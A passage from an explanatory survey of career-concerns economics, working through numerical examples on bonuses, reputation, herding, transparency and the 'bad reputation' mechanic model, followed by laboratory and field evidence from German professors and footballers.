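Stronger bonuses near retirement could also cause harm if they reward only this year's profit, because an executive about to leave would gain by cutting research whose benefits come later. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in a study that Hermalin and Weisbach describe, found that executives at the end of their careers were less inclined to invest in research and development. Murphy and Gibbons expected the same result in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, but they found that spending on research and on advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years.

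### When a bonus covers only part of the work

Gibbons and Murphy assume that a contract can refer to everything the client values. Suppose instead that a publisher's contract with a translator can specify the number of pages but not their quality. The publisher can then tie pay only to pages, so the incentive for quality has to come from the translator's concern for reputation.

Kaarbøe and Olsen study this problem over two periods with a worker who doesn't mind risk. Let f and g be the values to the publisher of one more unit of effort on pages and on quality. Let P and Q be the rewards that reputation provides for each. As in the earlier section on several clients, λ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. When the worker should do some of both, the best bonus on pages in the first period is

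f − P + λ(Q − g).

In the second period, the worker has no career concerns and the best bonus is f. Subtracting P follows the logic of Gibbons and Murphy's deduction for reputation. The last term corrects the balance between tasks. If reputation rewards quality more than the publisher values it, the translator polishes too much and delivers too few pages, so the publisher has to pay more per page.

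Suppose f and g are both 1, λ is 0.8, P is 0.2 and Q is 1.5. A publisher who considered only pages would offer a bonus of 0.8, bringing the total incentive for pages to 1. But a translator who puts effort of 1.5 into quality faces a marginal cost of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 for the first unit of effort on pages. This exceeds the incentive of 1, so they would put no effort into pages. The best first-period bonus is 1.2, higher than the second-period bonus of 1. Effort on pages then reaches its efficient level of 0.56, while effort on quality, at 1.06, remains too high.

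Bonuses can therefore be strongest early in a career for a reason unrelated to acquiring skills. This requires λ(Q − g) to exceed P, so that excessive reputational rewards for quality outweigh the rewards reputation already provides for pages. If reputation undervalues quality, the publisher instead lowers the bonus to avoid drawing effort away from quality. If a contract could refer to the translator's whole contribution, the publisher could reward that and let the translator divide the effort, and Gibbons and Murphy's pattern would return.

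Kaarbøe and Olsen also find that a noisier measure can call for a larger bonus. If page counts depend more on luck, other publishers learn less about talent from them, so P falls and the bonus has to rise to keep the tasks in balance. In the standard theory, noise lowers the bonus because it makes pay riskier, but this worker doesn't mind risk. With a risk-averse worker, noise would have both effects, which may help explain why studies have found both positive and negative correlations between risk and bonuses.

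Reputation can even reduce effort. The second-period contract pays the worker f for each unit of talent as well as effort, because both produce pages. If outside clients value a unit of talent at less than f, the employer lowers the fixed fee for a worker with a better reputation. The worker then has a reason to hide their talent by working less. Economists call this a ratchet effect, after firms that cut piece rates when workers show how fast they can work.

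### When other clients cannot see the contract

To judge a worker by past output, clients must subtract the effort that the worker's contract induced, but they often can't see the contract. Andersson (2002), in *Career concerns, contracts, and effort distortions*, studies the case where outsiders can see workers' incomes but not their contracts. He finds that effort is too high, and that the excess grows with turnover.

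The translator's position suggests why. Suppose other publishers see only what the translator earned last year and use that to judge the work. The present publisher has to break even, so it can raise the translator's income only if the translator produces more. The two can secretly agree on a higher bonus rate to increase output. If other publishers saw the new rate, they would expect more effort and adjust for it, but because they don't see it, they mistake some of the extra income for talent.

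Other publishers can anticipate and allow for such agreements, which puts the translator in another rat race. The present publisher knows the contract and can't be misled by it, so the agreement benefits the pair only if the translator is likely to leave. More turnover therefore increases the excess effort.

### Contracts that leave outsiders in doubt

An employer can also design a contract to influence what outsiders learn. In *Mixed up?* (Koch and Peyrache, 2006), everyone knows the worker's productivity at the start, so the usual career concerns don't arise. But effort teaches the worker skills that outsiders can't observe, and the employer can create career concerns by making outsiders unsure whether the worker made the effort.

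Suppose an agency hires a beginner. The first book succeeds half the time if the beginner makes an effort and otherwise fails. Effort costs the beginner 0.5 and builds skills worth 0.8 to any later client. A success is worth 1.2 to the agency. Outsiders can see the contract, and the beginner's pay can't be negative.

A bonus of 1 for success guarantees effort, because a 50% chance of earning it covers the cost of effort. Outsiders know this, so they assume the beginner has acquired the skills even if the book fails. Later pay doesn't depend on the result, and the agency expects to gain 0.5 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.1.

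If the agency offers a bonus of only 0.6, later clients can no longer be sure that the beginner made the effort. In equilibrium the beginner does so with probability 2/3. A success proves the effort was made, and later clients pay 0.8 for the skills. After a failure, they think it equally likely that the beginner was unlucky or idle, so they pay 0.4. Success therefore brings the beginner the 0.6 bonus plus 0.4 more from later clients, a total of 1, which makes the beginner just willing to work. Books now succeed only a third of the time, but the agency earns 0.6 on each success, so its expected gain is 0.2, twice as much as before.

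The agency gains, but the beginner loses more. The beginner's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the joint gain falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A beginner who could pay for the training would buy it at the start, and the agency would then prefer to guarantee effort. Koch and Peyrache show that doubt is worth creating only if the employer can't charge for training upfront. The skills must also be useful to other clients, since otherwise later pay wouldn't depend on them.

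The same idea applies to job descriptions and recruitment. An employer may be vague about which task a worker should pursue, or choose not to screen applicants fully even when a perfect test is free, because the remaining doubt motivates workers to prove themselves.

### Why identical workers may get different bonuses

In Koch and Peyrache's model, a failure damages the worker less when outsiders expect more effort, so each contract has only one equilibrium. When effort and productivity are complements, a failure can instead do more damage when outsiders expect more effort, so the same bonus may produce either hard work or none. Gan and Li look for the cheapest way to guarantee effort whatever outsiders expect.

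Return to the example with two equilibria from the previous section, with V = 1 and an effort cost of 0.2. Effort raises the translator's average chance of success by 0.4, so it is worthwhile only if success brings a total reward of at least 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Part of this reward can be a bonus, and the rest is the difference in later pay between success and failure. If clients think a fraction q of translators work, that difference is

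D(q) = q/(2 + 4q) + q/(8 − 4q).

The reputational reward for effort is 0 when clients expect nobody to work and 5/12, or about 0.42, when they expect everyone to. A bonus of about 0.08 is therefore enough if clients expect effort, but 0.5 is needed if they don't. An agency that offers everyone 0.08 may get full effort or none.

Offering everyone a bonus just above 0.5 removes the bad outcome, but it is expensive. The agency can spend less by offering that bonus to only half its translators and a smaller one to the rest. The first half will work even if success does nothing for their reputation. Clients know how the agency distributes bonuses, so they can be sure that at least half the translators work. Since D(½) is 0.21, success then raises any translator's later pay by at least 0.21, and a bonus just above 0.29 is enough for the other half. Once clients realise that these translators will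 work too, everyone works.

Clients must not know which translator received which bonus. If they knew a translator had been offered 0.29, they might expect that translator to slack, and success would then not improve the translator's reputation. When clients can't see individual bonuses, they judge every translator as a member of a group in which many certainly worked, so failure damages a translator's reputation equally whether the bonus was small or large.

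The agency can repeat the argument with more groups. With four, the best-paid quarter works regardless, so a bonus of 0.38 is enough for the next quarter, and so on. All the bonuses in the table need a tiny addition to break ties.

| Bonuses for success | Average bonus |
|---|---|
| 0.50 for everyone | 0.50 |
| 0.50 for half, 0.29 for half | 0.40 |
| 0.50, 0.38, 0.29 and 0.20 for a quarter each | 0.34 |
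| Spread continuously from 0.50 down to 0.08 | 0.29 |

Gan and Li prove that the continuous spread is the cheapest policy. For every bonus b in the range, just enough translators receive more than b that b is sufficient for those offered it. In the example, a quarter of translators receive more than 0.38 and half more than 0.29. If D sometimes falls as expected effort rises, the best policy may give the same bonus to a sizeable group, but it still spreads bonuses whenever D(1) is above the lowest value of D. In an additive model such as Gibbons and Murphy's, D doesn't depend on expected effort, so a single bonus is enough.

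The policy costs much more than offering everyone 0.08 because Gan and Li assume that the employer insists on effort in every equilibrium. An employer confident that clients expected hard work could reasonably take the risk of paying less. The policy also requires the employer to commit publicly to the whole distribution of bonuses. Otherwise it would be tempted to let clients believe in the large bonuses and then not offer them.

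Few firms announce a lottery over bonuses, but Gan and Li argue that ordinary practices can have the same effect. A firm may let recruits bargain within a published range, or let hiring managers set offers for reasons unrelated to productivity. Outsiders then know the range but not where any individual falls in it. If workers privately know their own ability, the best policy changes slightly, and the firm guarantees everyone a minimum bonus while privately offering some workers more.

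The model predicts wider pay gaps between similar workers where future pay matters more, and where the most productive workers more often move to the highest-paying employers. Gan and Li point out that wage inequality in West Germany rose as productive workers became more concentrated in high-paying firms. This fits their prediction but does not test it, because the same concentration would also widen pay gaps between workers of different ability.

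Their analysis also gives workers a reason to favour openness about pay. If the law made every bonus public, the agency in the example could no longer use one translator's large bonus to motivate another. To be sure of effort, it would have to offer every translator a bonus of 0.5, which would remove the inequality and raise the average bonus by about 70 per cent.

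## What else do workers do to look productive?

A translator can protect their reputation by working hard on an easy novel or by turning down a difficult one. Managers who choose investments, advisers who recommend them and mechanics who decide what a car needs face similar choices. Their clients pay mainly for good judgement, and concern for reputation can make that judgement worse.

### Avoiding projects that test ability

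The second half of Holmstrom's paper is about a manager who chooses investments for a firm. Neither the manager nor the firm knows whether the manager is talented. Only the manager sees which projects are available, so the manager can propose one or claim that none is worth proposing.

Suppose the manager is equally likely to be talented or not. Two projects cost the firm the same, pay the same if they succeed, and succeed 60 per cent of the time overall. The last two columns show the probability the firm then assigns to the manager being talented.

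| Project | Chance of success if talented | Chance of success if not | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Unrevealing | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

Either way, the manager's reputation will on average be 0.5, where it started. If later pay rises in proportion to reputation, both projects are gambles with no expected gain for the manager. A manager who doesn't mind risk will propose whichever project the firm prefers. One who dislikes risk prefers the unrevealing project to the revealing one, but would rather propose neither, however profitable they are for the firm.

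A fixed salary doesn't solve this, because other firms will bid for a manager whose reputation has risen. Holmstrom suggested giving the manager a stake in the outcome. He thought stock options might work better than shares because the manager loses nothing on them if the project fails, but he didn't prove it.

The problem gets worse if the manager can't prove how promising a project is. In Holmstrom's second example, a project gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. It succeeds half the time under an untalented manager and with probability s under a talented one. The manager sees s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but the firm doesn't. The firm wants the manager to invest whenever s is above ½.

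Suppose the firm expects the manager to do this. The average s among projects that go ahead is then 0.75, so the firm raises the manager's reputation from 0.5 to 0.6 after a success and lowers it to 0.33 after a failure. A manager who sees an s of 0.55 will succeed with probability 0.525, so the manager expects a reputation of 0.47 after investing and 0.5 after doing nothing. The expected reputation after investing equals 0.5 only when s is 0.75, because the firm judges every project as if its s were the average.

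The manager therefore invests only if s is above 0.75. Once the firm realises this, it takes the average s to be 0.875, which becomes the new break-even point, and so on up to 1. In the only equilibrium, the manager never invests, even though the manager doesn't dislike risk and a project with an s of 0.9 would gain the firm 0.4 on average.

Holmstrom noted that these results would be weaker if talented managers tended to see more promising projects, because proposing one would then be evidence of talent. They would also be weaker if managers knew that the firm underrated them, because those managers would welcome a test. He also suggested that firms have detailed, centralised procedures for approving investments partly because they need to judge their managers fairly.

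### Paying for failure and for idleness

Bonuses can correct only part of the problem, according to *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation* (Caruana and Celentani, 2002). In the paper's model, a skilled manager always knows whether a project will succeed and an unskilled one never does. Projects are profitable on average, so an unskilled manager should invest.

Suppose half of managers are skilled and 60 per cent of projects succeed. If all managers did what was best for the firm, only skilled managers would turn a project down, and only unskilled ones would fail. An unskilled manager who invested would have a reputation of 0.5 after a success and zero after a failure, or 0.3 on average, but one who turned the project down would have a reputation of 1.

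To persuade unskilled managers to invest, the firm may have to pay well after a failure. Caruana and Celentani suggest that this may explain golden parachutes, the large payments some executives receive when they are dismissed. Even with the best one-year contracts, only managers who start with a good reputation invest efficiently. Those with a middling reputation invest too little, and those with a poor one invest too much. A binding long-term contract would remove the distortion, but one side would want to break it after learning more about the manager's skill.

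Workers who care about their reputation may also seek out tests of their ability. Suppose firms hire only managers with a reputation above 0.5, and pay them the amount by which it exceeds 0.5. The revealing project in the first table then has a 0.6 chance of bringing the manager later pay of 0.25, an average of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The manager would earn nothing later by avoiding the project, so there is nothing to lose by trying it and failing.

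*Rewarding Idleness* (Canidio and Gall, 2018) studies young workers who can attempt a difficult, visible task or stay idle. Workers don't bear the firm's losses, so they may attempt the task even when they know it will probably lose money. The employer can respond by paying them to stay idle or by making idleness more pleasant, for instance with swimming pools and climbing walls.

The distortion disappears if workers can accept a low enough wage, which may have to be negative, in return for the chance to prove themselves. Workers without savings can't do this, so firms learn too little about those who look unpromising but might turn out to be excellent. Canidio and Gall cite an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group in which consultants strongly resisted compulsory time off, then reported that it had improved their work for clients. This fits the model, though people may resist time off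 for many reasons.

### Copying an earlier adviser

Suppose a publisher asks two readers in turn whether a foreign novel will sell, and the second knows what the first advised. Half of all readers are skilled, but nobody knows which. A skilled reader's impression is right 80 per cent of the time and an unskilled reader's 50 per cent. Half of such novels sell, and everyone eventually learns whether this one does. Both readers want the publisher to think them skilled.

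Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in a similar position may copy one another and ignore their own information. In their model, skilled managers tend to make the same mistakes because they respond to the same evidence, while unskilled managers' mistakes are unrelated. In the extreme case, two skilled managers always form the same impression of the evidence.

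The first reader predicts the novel will fail, but the second privately thinks it will sell. The two impressions cancel out, so the second reader considers success and failure equally likely. The table shows the second reader's reputation if the publisher believes both reports are honest.

| Second reader's report | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first, skilled readers' mistakes shared | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
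| Contradicts the first, skilled readers' mistakes shared | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Either report, all mistakes independent | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The second reader's reputation hardly suffers if both readers are wrong, since misleading evidence could have fooled two skilled people, but it suffers far more if only the second reader is wrong. The second reader therefore agrees with the first, whatever they really think. The publisher foresees this, so it learns nothing from the second report it paid for.

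The last row of the table suggests that copying requires shared mistakes, as Scharfstein and Stein concluded. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this is true only in a special case (here, when exactly half of novels sell). Suppose instead that 60 per cent sell and that all mistakes are independent. The first reader recommends buying and the second has a poor impression. The two impressions again cancel out, so the second reader thinks the novel has a 60 per cent chance of selling. Agreeing with the first reader now brings an average reputation of 0.48, compared with 0.42 for disagreeing, because the novel is more likely to sell than not.

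Whether this harms the publisher depends on how much a flop loses. If a success earns 1 and a flop loses 2, a novel with a 60 per cent chance of success loses 0.2 on average, and an honest second report would have prevented the purchase. If a flop loses only 1, the publisher should buy the novel anyway. The second reader cares about being right and ignores the size of the loss.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when advisers' mistakes are independent, a single adviser can be honest as long as neither outcome looks too likely beforehand. In the example, the novel's chance of success must be between 35 and 65 per cent for a reader to be honest. The first reader's recommendation raises it to 74 per cent, above this range. The publisher could therefore get two honest reports by not showing the first to the second reader, who would then start from 60 per cent. If advisers can all see the earlier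 advice, copying is certain to begin once the line of advisers is long enough.

### Seeing results and seeing decisions

An expert can also conform when there is no one to copy, by doing what clients expect a talented person to do. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that this behavior depends on whether clients see the expert's decisions or only the results.

His main example fits a fund manager deciding whether to buy shares in a company that may soon receive a takeover bid. The chance of a bid is 50%. Half of managers are talented, but none of them knows whether they are. Talented managers always recognise a coming bid, but when none is coming they are right only half the time. Untalented managers are right half the time in both cases. A decision succeeds if the manager buys before a bid or stays out when there is none.

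If investors see only whether the decision succeeded, the manager does best by following their own impression. They then succeed five times in eight. Their reputation rises from ½ to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. (Prat prints 2/5 for the second figure, but the average has to be ½.)

If investors also see whether the manager bought, they can work out what the right decision was. The next table shows the manager's reputation if investors expect the decision to follow the manager's own impression.

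| Decision | Reputation if a bid comes | Reputation if no bid comes |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying is never worse for the manager's reputation and is sometimes better, so the manager buys even when they expect no bid. Following their own impression therefore can't be an equilibrium. In the best outcome still possible, the manager makes the same decision every time and succeeds only half the time, and investors learn nothing about talent. The extra information thus leaves investors with worse decisions and less knowledge of which managers are able. In the earlier section on information, by contrast, students worked harder when employers withheld exact marks, but employers learned less about them.

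The problem arises only if one impression is much better evidence of talent than the other. If talented managers could also recognise the absence of a bid at least 75 per cent of the time, staying out would no longer look so bad. Managers would follow their own impressions even when investors could see their decisions, and seeing those decisions would help investors judge talent.

Prat's remedy for conformity is for clients to commit to not looking at the expert's decisions, or at least not until the results are known. This commitment is hard to keep, because once the expert has decided, clients always learn more by looking. Clients can safely see more of an expert's decisions when they are also more likely to see the results, since fear of a visible failure discourages conformity. Prat points out that Sweden gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government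 has implemented it.

*The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes a market in which fund managers with good reputations gather their own information while those with poor reputations herd. Frequent disclosure of portfolios protects investors but could also make it easier for managers with poor reputations to copy others.

### The honest mechanic

In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), a mechanic's concern for reputation destroys a whole market. Customers are unsure about the mechanic's honesty rather than productivity, and the mechanic knows from the start whether they are honest.

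Motorists visit a mechanic one after another, each only once. Every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Motorists can see the mechanic's past repairs but not whether they were the right ones. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. An honest one cares about the customer, so both gain 1 from the right repair and lose 2 from the wrong one. A motorist who stays away gets 0.

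Suppose motorists think there is a 10 per cent chance that the mechanic is dishonest, and expect an honest one to make the right repair. The average motorist loses ½ by hiring a dishonest mechanic, so motorists will hire as long as the chance of dishonesty is no more than two thirds. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest one does so half the time, so a single tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest, and each new engine doubles the odds of dishonesty. After four engines in a row, the chance of dishonesty is 64 per cent. A fifth would raise it to 78 per cent, and motorists would stop hiring.

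Now suppose an honest mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and the next car needs a new engine too. Replacing it brings the mechanic a gain of 1 today but no more customers. A needless tune-up brings a loss of 2 today but proves the mechanic's honesty. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest and δ is 0.9, the mechanic's future gains are worth 9 today. The tune-up is then worth 7 in total, so the mechanic chooses it.

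The fifth motorist can foresee this. Even an honest mechanic will now do a tune-up whatever the car needs, so the motorist expects to lose ½ and stays away. Four engine replacements are therefore enough to drive customers away, so a mechanic who has replaced three engines has the same reason to avoid a fourth, and the fourth motorist stays away too. The same reasoning applies back to the first motorist, so nobody ever hires the mechanic. This result holds for any initial chance of dishonesty above zero, however small.

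Wolitzky (2024) shows in his MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets* that the market collapses if δ is above (u + w)/(2u + w), where u is the gain from the right repair and w is the loss from the wrong one. This threshold is 0.75 here. A less patient mechanic would replace the engine. Patience strengthens the incentive for useful effort in the basic career-concerns model, but here it strengthens the incentive to make the wrong repair. If motorists don't always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, some trade is possible, but the honest mechanic's average gain still falls towards zero as δ approaches 1.

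#### What brings the customers back

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies what causes the collapse in a wider range of markets. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the worker does to be worth hiring must risk looking like bad behaviour. The worker must also be able to avoid suspicion by doing something customers don't want, as the mechanic does with a needless tune-up. The translator who catered to two opposed publishers also did unwanted work to influence beliefs, but both publishers still hired the translator.

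If motorists have even slightly unreliable information about whether past repairs were right, a patient mechanic's reputation still does harm. But the collapse can't happen if motorists see exactly what the mechanic would do in each case, because an honest mechanic could then prove their honesty by doing good work.

Trade also survives if enough mechanics are unconditionally honest, meaning that they make the right repair regardless of their reputation. In the example, motorists always hire if more than a third of mechanics are of this type, because their good work outweighs the losses from all the others. When dishonest and unconditionally honest mechanics are both rare, the honest ones have to be far more common than the dishonest ones to make a difference.

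A mechanic could instead pay customers. If the payment is more than ½, a motorist gains from hiring even a mechanic who always does a tune-up. The payment also proves that the mechanic is honest, because dishonest mechanics in the model never pay, though in reality they might make the same offer. A smaller payment doesn't help, because motorists still stay away when they expect a needless tune-up.

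Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if customers have long-term interests too. A company with many vehicles, for example, might accept one risky repair to learn whether it can trust the mechanic with the rest. But Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) find in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* that even when an expert wants to keep a client for as long as possible, the pressure to impress can be excessive unless both sides settle on extremely wasteful behaviour.

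Customers with short memories avoid the collapse in a less useful way. If motorists in the example could see only the last four repairs, they would still hire a mechanic after four new engines. An honest mechanic could then safely make the right repair every time, but motorists would also keep hiring a dishonest one. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, finds that when customers see only a fixed number of recent periods, any memory long enough for them to learn something useful also tempts the mechanic to make the wrong repair.

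## What do experiments and real careers show?

A test of career concerns has to separate effort made for reputation from effort made for pay promised in a contract, and both from changes in who does the work. Suppose an agency starts paying its translators bonuses, and the next year's books are better. Translators may have worked harder, either to earn this year's bonus or to build a record that will bring them better pay later. Or they may have worked no harder, and the books improved because better translators joined the agency and weaker ones left. At the company installing car windows, such changes in staff explained about half of the rise in output.

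It also helps to know what clients know about a worker, because in theory the worker's effort depends on how uncertain clients are about their productivity. Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, point out that researchers can seldom observe what clients know in real careers. In a laboratory, researchers can set what clients know.

### A laboratory market for hidden ability

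Koch and colleagues ran their experiment with 84 students in Bonn and London. Each group had three workers and four employers, and played 12 rounds. At the start of each round, the computer drew a new productivity for each worker from the whole numbers 0 to 19, all equally likely. Without seeing this number, the worker then chose an effort between 0 and 19. An effort of 5 cost 1.80, and an effort of 12 cost 6.84.

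Employers then bid for the workers, and the employer a worker chose earned that worker's productivity minus the wage. Effort was worth nothing to employers, so a worker could use it only to look more productive. All employers saw the worker's result, which was productivity plus effort, and in half the groups they also saw productivity itself.

Luck did not affect the result, so employers who knew how much effort to expect could subtract it and find productivity exactly. One more unit of effort should therefore have raised the wage by 1. The twelfth unit cost 0.91 and the thirteenth 1.10, so predicted effort was 12. This prediction assumes that a better result never lowers employers' opinion of a worker. Without that assumption, any effort from 0 to 12 could be an equilibrium. When employers saw productivity, predicted effort was zero.

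Effort averaged 6.96 when productivity was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible, and it was higher with hidden productivity in every round. Reputation therefore made students work harder, but the difference of 2.8 is less than a quarter of the predicted 12.

Much of the effort in the groups with visible productivity was probably a mistake. Workers could not choose effort below zero, so every mistake raised the average. Mistakes also cost them little, since workers in these groups ended the round with a loss on only 11 of the 129 occasions when they made some effort. Their average effort fell to about 3 as they gained experience.

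#### Why effort stopped short of the prediction

The wage offers confirm that employers rewarded effort only when they couldn't distinguish it from productivity. When productivity was hidden, one more unit of effort raised the average offer by 0.43, much less than 1, and the two highest offers, which mattered most to workers, by 0.47. When productivity was visible, the average offer rose by just 0.02. At a reward of 0.47 per unit, the most profitable effort was 5, as Koch and colleagues also calculate, because the fifth unit cost 0.46 and the sixth 0.53. The students worked slightly harder than that.

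Employers gave results so little weight partly because workers behaved so differently from one another. The standard deviation of effort was 4.89, and half of the employers said afterwards that they had thought workers were choosing very different levels. An employer who thinks this can't subtract a single expected effort from output to estimate productivity, so variation in effort obscures productivity just as luck does. The variance of productivity in the experiment was 33 and that of effort was 24, so the usual formula gives a weight on output of 33/(33 + 24), or 0.58. A reward of 0.58 justifies an effort of 6, close to what the students chose. The theory's mechanism worked, but the incentive was weaker because employers didn't know exactly how much effort to expect, as the theory assumes clients do.

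Employers also had to learn how much to discount a good result. In the first six rounds, 77 per cent of accepted offers lost money for the employer, compared with 36 per cent in the last six. This was partly because a worker usually went to the employer who overestimated them most. After the eighth round, Koch and colleagues asked employers what productivity they would expect behind each possible result, and the average answers were close to the truth.

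### Does effort fall in the last period?

Workers in that experiment chose effort only once for each productivity, so we can't use it to study the end of a career. We can use an earlier experiment, *Career Concerns in a Simple Experimental Labour Market* (Irlenbusch and Sliwka, 2003), in which 112 students in Erfurt played rounds of two periods each. Workers kept the same productivity for both periods, and employers bid for them at the start of each period. Employers received the whole output, including the part due to effort. Before bidding for the second period, every employer saw each worker's first-period output. In some groups, employers also saw productivity.

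| Experiment | What employers saw | Effort predicted | Effort observed | Last-period effort predicted | Last-period effort observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | Result only | 12 | 6.96 | No last period | No last period |
| Koch and colleagues | Result and productivity | 0 | 4.17 | No last period | No last period |
| Irlenbusch and Sliwka | Output only | 12 | 3.54 | 0 | 2.52 |
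| Irlenbusch and Sliwka | Output and productivity | 0 | 5.60 | 0 | 3.14 |

When employers could not see productivity, effort fell in the last period, but not to zero. It also fell when they could see productivity, although the theory predicts no effort at all in that case. Most surprisingly, workers tried harder in the first period when productivity was visible than when it was hidden. Only 13 groups produced usable data, and neither this difference nor the fall in effort under hidden productivity was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

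Irlenbusch and Sliwka think that workers were building a reputation for repaying generous wages with effort, rather than for talent. In experiments of this kind, many people repay generosity this way even when they gain nothing by it. Here each extra unit of pay went with about 0.2 units more effort, in the last period as well as the first. Employers would therefore like to know which workers repay generosity. If they can see productivity, they can work out effort exactly, and a worker who tries hard in the first period shows that they are likely to try again. Employers paid more to workers who had shown this, with each extra unit of visible effort raising the second wage by 0.32.

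When clients can't see a worker's productivity, they may mistake effort for talent and idleness for a lack of talent, so effort is a poor way for the worker to show willingness.

Koch and colleagues designed their later experiment so that neither employers nor workers had a favour to return. Employers gained nothing from effort and offered a wage only after the worker had chosen how much effort to make. Visible effort then had almost no effect on wages, and effort was higher when productivity was hidden, as the theory predicts.

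That doesn't fully explain the earlier result. If the wish to repay employers simply added to career concerns, effort under hidden productivity should have been higher in Erfurt than in Bonn and London, but it was only half as high. Koch and colleagues suggest that the Erfurt groups may have settled on one of the low-effort equilibria. The two experiments also differ in several ways, so it is hard to say what reversed the result.

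The Erfurt experiment matters for real clients because most of them value effort. In the basic model, a log of the translator's hours adds nothing once editors have read the book, because editors think all translators are equally willing to work. If some translators are consistently more conscientious than others, and editors want to find them, the log becomes worth showing.

### Professors whose next post depends on their record

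A reform of German academic pay let researchers separate all three influences on output in real careers. Universities used to pay professors by age. They now pay a basic wage and offer bonuses that can more than double it. Some bonuses act as explicit incentives by rewarding work in the current post. Others are meant to attract or retain professors and depend on past publications, grants and teaching. Professors often need an offer from another university to negotiate these, so competition between universities determines how much a good reputation raises pay, much as competition does in the basic model.

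*Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation* (Ytsma, 2022) compares academics who began their first tenured post just after the reform with others who began just before it, on the old scheme. Performance pay raised the number of publications by 14 to 18 per cent, or almost one extra paper every three years. Some bonuses depend on reputation, while others reward work in the current post. The two kinds began to matter at different points in a career, so Ytsma could separate their effects. The whole increase came in response to the bonuses that depend on reputation.

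Ytsma measured selection by looking at professors on the old scheme, who could join the new one by changing post or renegotiating. Pay under the old scheme rose with age, so older professors had more to lose by switching. The pattern of switching by age indicates that performance pay attracted the more productive academics. In a simple comparison of professors on the two schemes, some of this selection would have looked like extra effort.

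The average quality of publications fell by 9 to 10 per cent, or about 3.6 fewer citations. The least productive academics increased their output most. The most productive also published more papers, but not more of the highest quality. Those in the middle published no more than before and wrote fewer high-quality papers. Quantity is easier to measure than quality, and the theory of several tasks predicts that a worker will favour the task that outsiders can judge more clearly, as the translator did with two books.

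This is strong evidence that people work for a reward the market will set later, but weaker evidence that the market sets it by learning about their talent. A university might offer more to a professor with many papers because they suggest talent, or because it likes to reward achievement, and the professor would write more papers in either case.

### Footballers hoping for selection

Researchers can't assign career prospects at random, as Miklós-Thal and Ullrich (2016) point out in *Career Prospects and Effort Incentives*. Football comes close to such an experiment, because German clubs employ players of many nationalities. When a country qualifies for the European Championship, its players gain a valuable chance to take part that their colleagues from non-qualifying countries lack.

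In the working paper *Effort in Nomination Contests*, Miklós-Thal and Ullrich (2010) study 164 players from countries at the 2008 championship and 81 from elsewhere over two seasons in the top German league. They compare each player's performance before and after his country qualified, which removes lasting differences in talent, and use the players from elsewhere to account for anything else that changed. Both groups played for the same clubs, so differences in their contracts are unlikely to explain the result.

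National coaches had to choose 23 players. Players who were almost certain of a place, or had no chance of one, had little to gain from another good match, and those who were almost certain could lose their place through injury. The incentive should therefore have been strongest for players in between, like the junior employee close to the promotion threshold in an earlier section. Miklós-Thal and Ullrich measured a player's chances by the share of his country's last 15 matches he had played in. The table gives their estimates for a player who had appeared in 30 per cent of them.

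| Measure of club performance | Change after the country qualified |
|---|---|
| Shots on goal per minute | +25% |
| Minutes played per match | +9% |
| Passes received per minute | +8% |
| Ball contacts per minute | +7% |
| Grade from the magazine Sportal | +6% |

The estimate for shots is the least certain. For players who had appeared in more than about two thirds of their country's matches, the effect turned negative. It was also negative in duels for the ball, where the risk of injury is high. Players with no recent appearances for their country didn't change.

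Miklós-Thal and Ullrich infer effort from these measures of performance, some of which also depend on other people. A player receives more passes only if teammates send them, and the club's coach decides how long he stays on the field. But these influences alone would not easily explain why the effect rises and then falls with a player's chances, exactly where the incentive does.

Age mattered as well. In *Uncertainty Creates Incentives for Footballers*, a summary of the study, the research institute ZEW reports that 20-year-olds competing for selection averaged 4.5 more ball contacts per match than other players their age, compared with a league average of 57. At 30, players competing for selection had about one fewer contact than others. ZEW's explanation is that a championship does more for the rest of a young player's career. Coaches also know less about a 20-year-old, so one good season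 can change their minds more. Both reasons are part of the theory, and the comparison can't separate them.

#### When better-known workers try harder

However, when workers compete for a limited number of good positions, effort need not fall steadily as employers learn about their ability. In *Belief Precision and Effort Incentives in Promotion Contests*, Miklós-Thal and Ullrich (2015) show that the incentive to exert effort in such contests is strongest when employers are moderately sure of a worker's ability.

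A fixed promotion threshold produces the same pattern. Suppose a worker's reputation is half a unit below the threshold, promotion is worth 1 and the noise variance is 1. The marginal gain from effort is then the increase in the chance of promotion per unit of extra effort. Under the updating rule, this gain is 0.17 when the variance of productivity is 4, 0.22 when it is 1, and 0.03 when it is 0.25. When employers know very little about the worker, their opinion may move a long way in either direction, so a little more effort is unlikely to change whether the worker is promoted. When they know a great deal, their opinion hardly moves, so the worker will probably stay below the threshold regardless of effort.

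When a study finds that effort rises early in a career, the workers' pay may depend on reaching the next post, so the finding doesn't refute the idea of career concerns.

### Young fund managers play safe

Studies of fund managers reveal more about caution than about effort, because investments are visible but nobody can see how hard a manager thinks about them.

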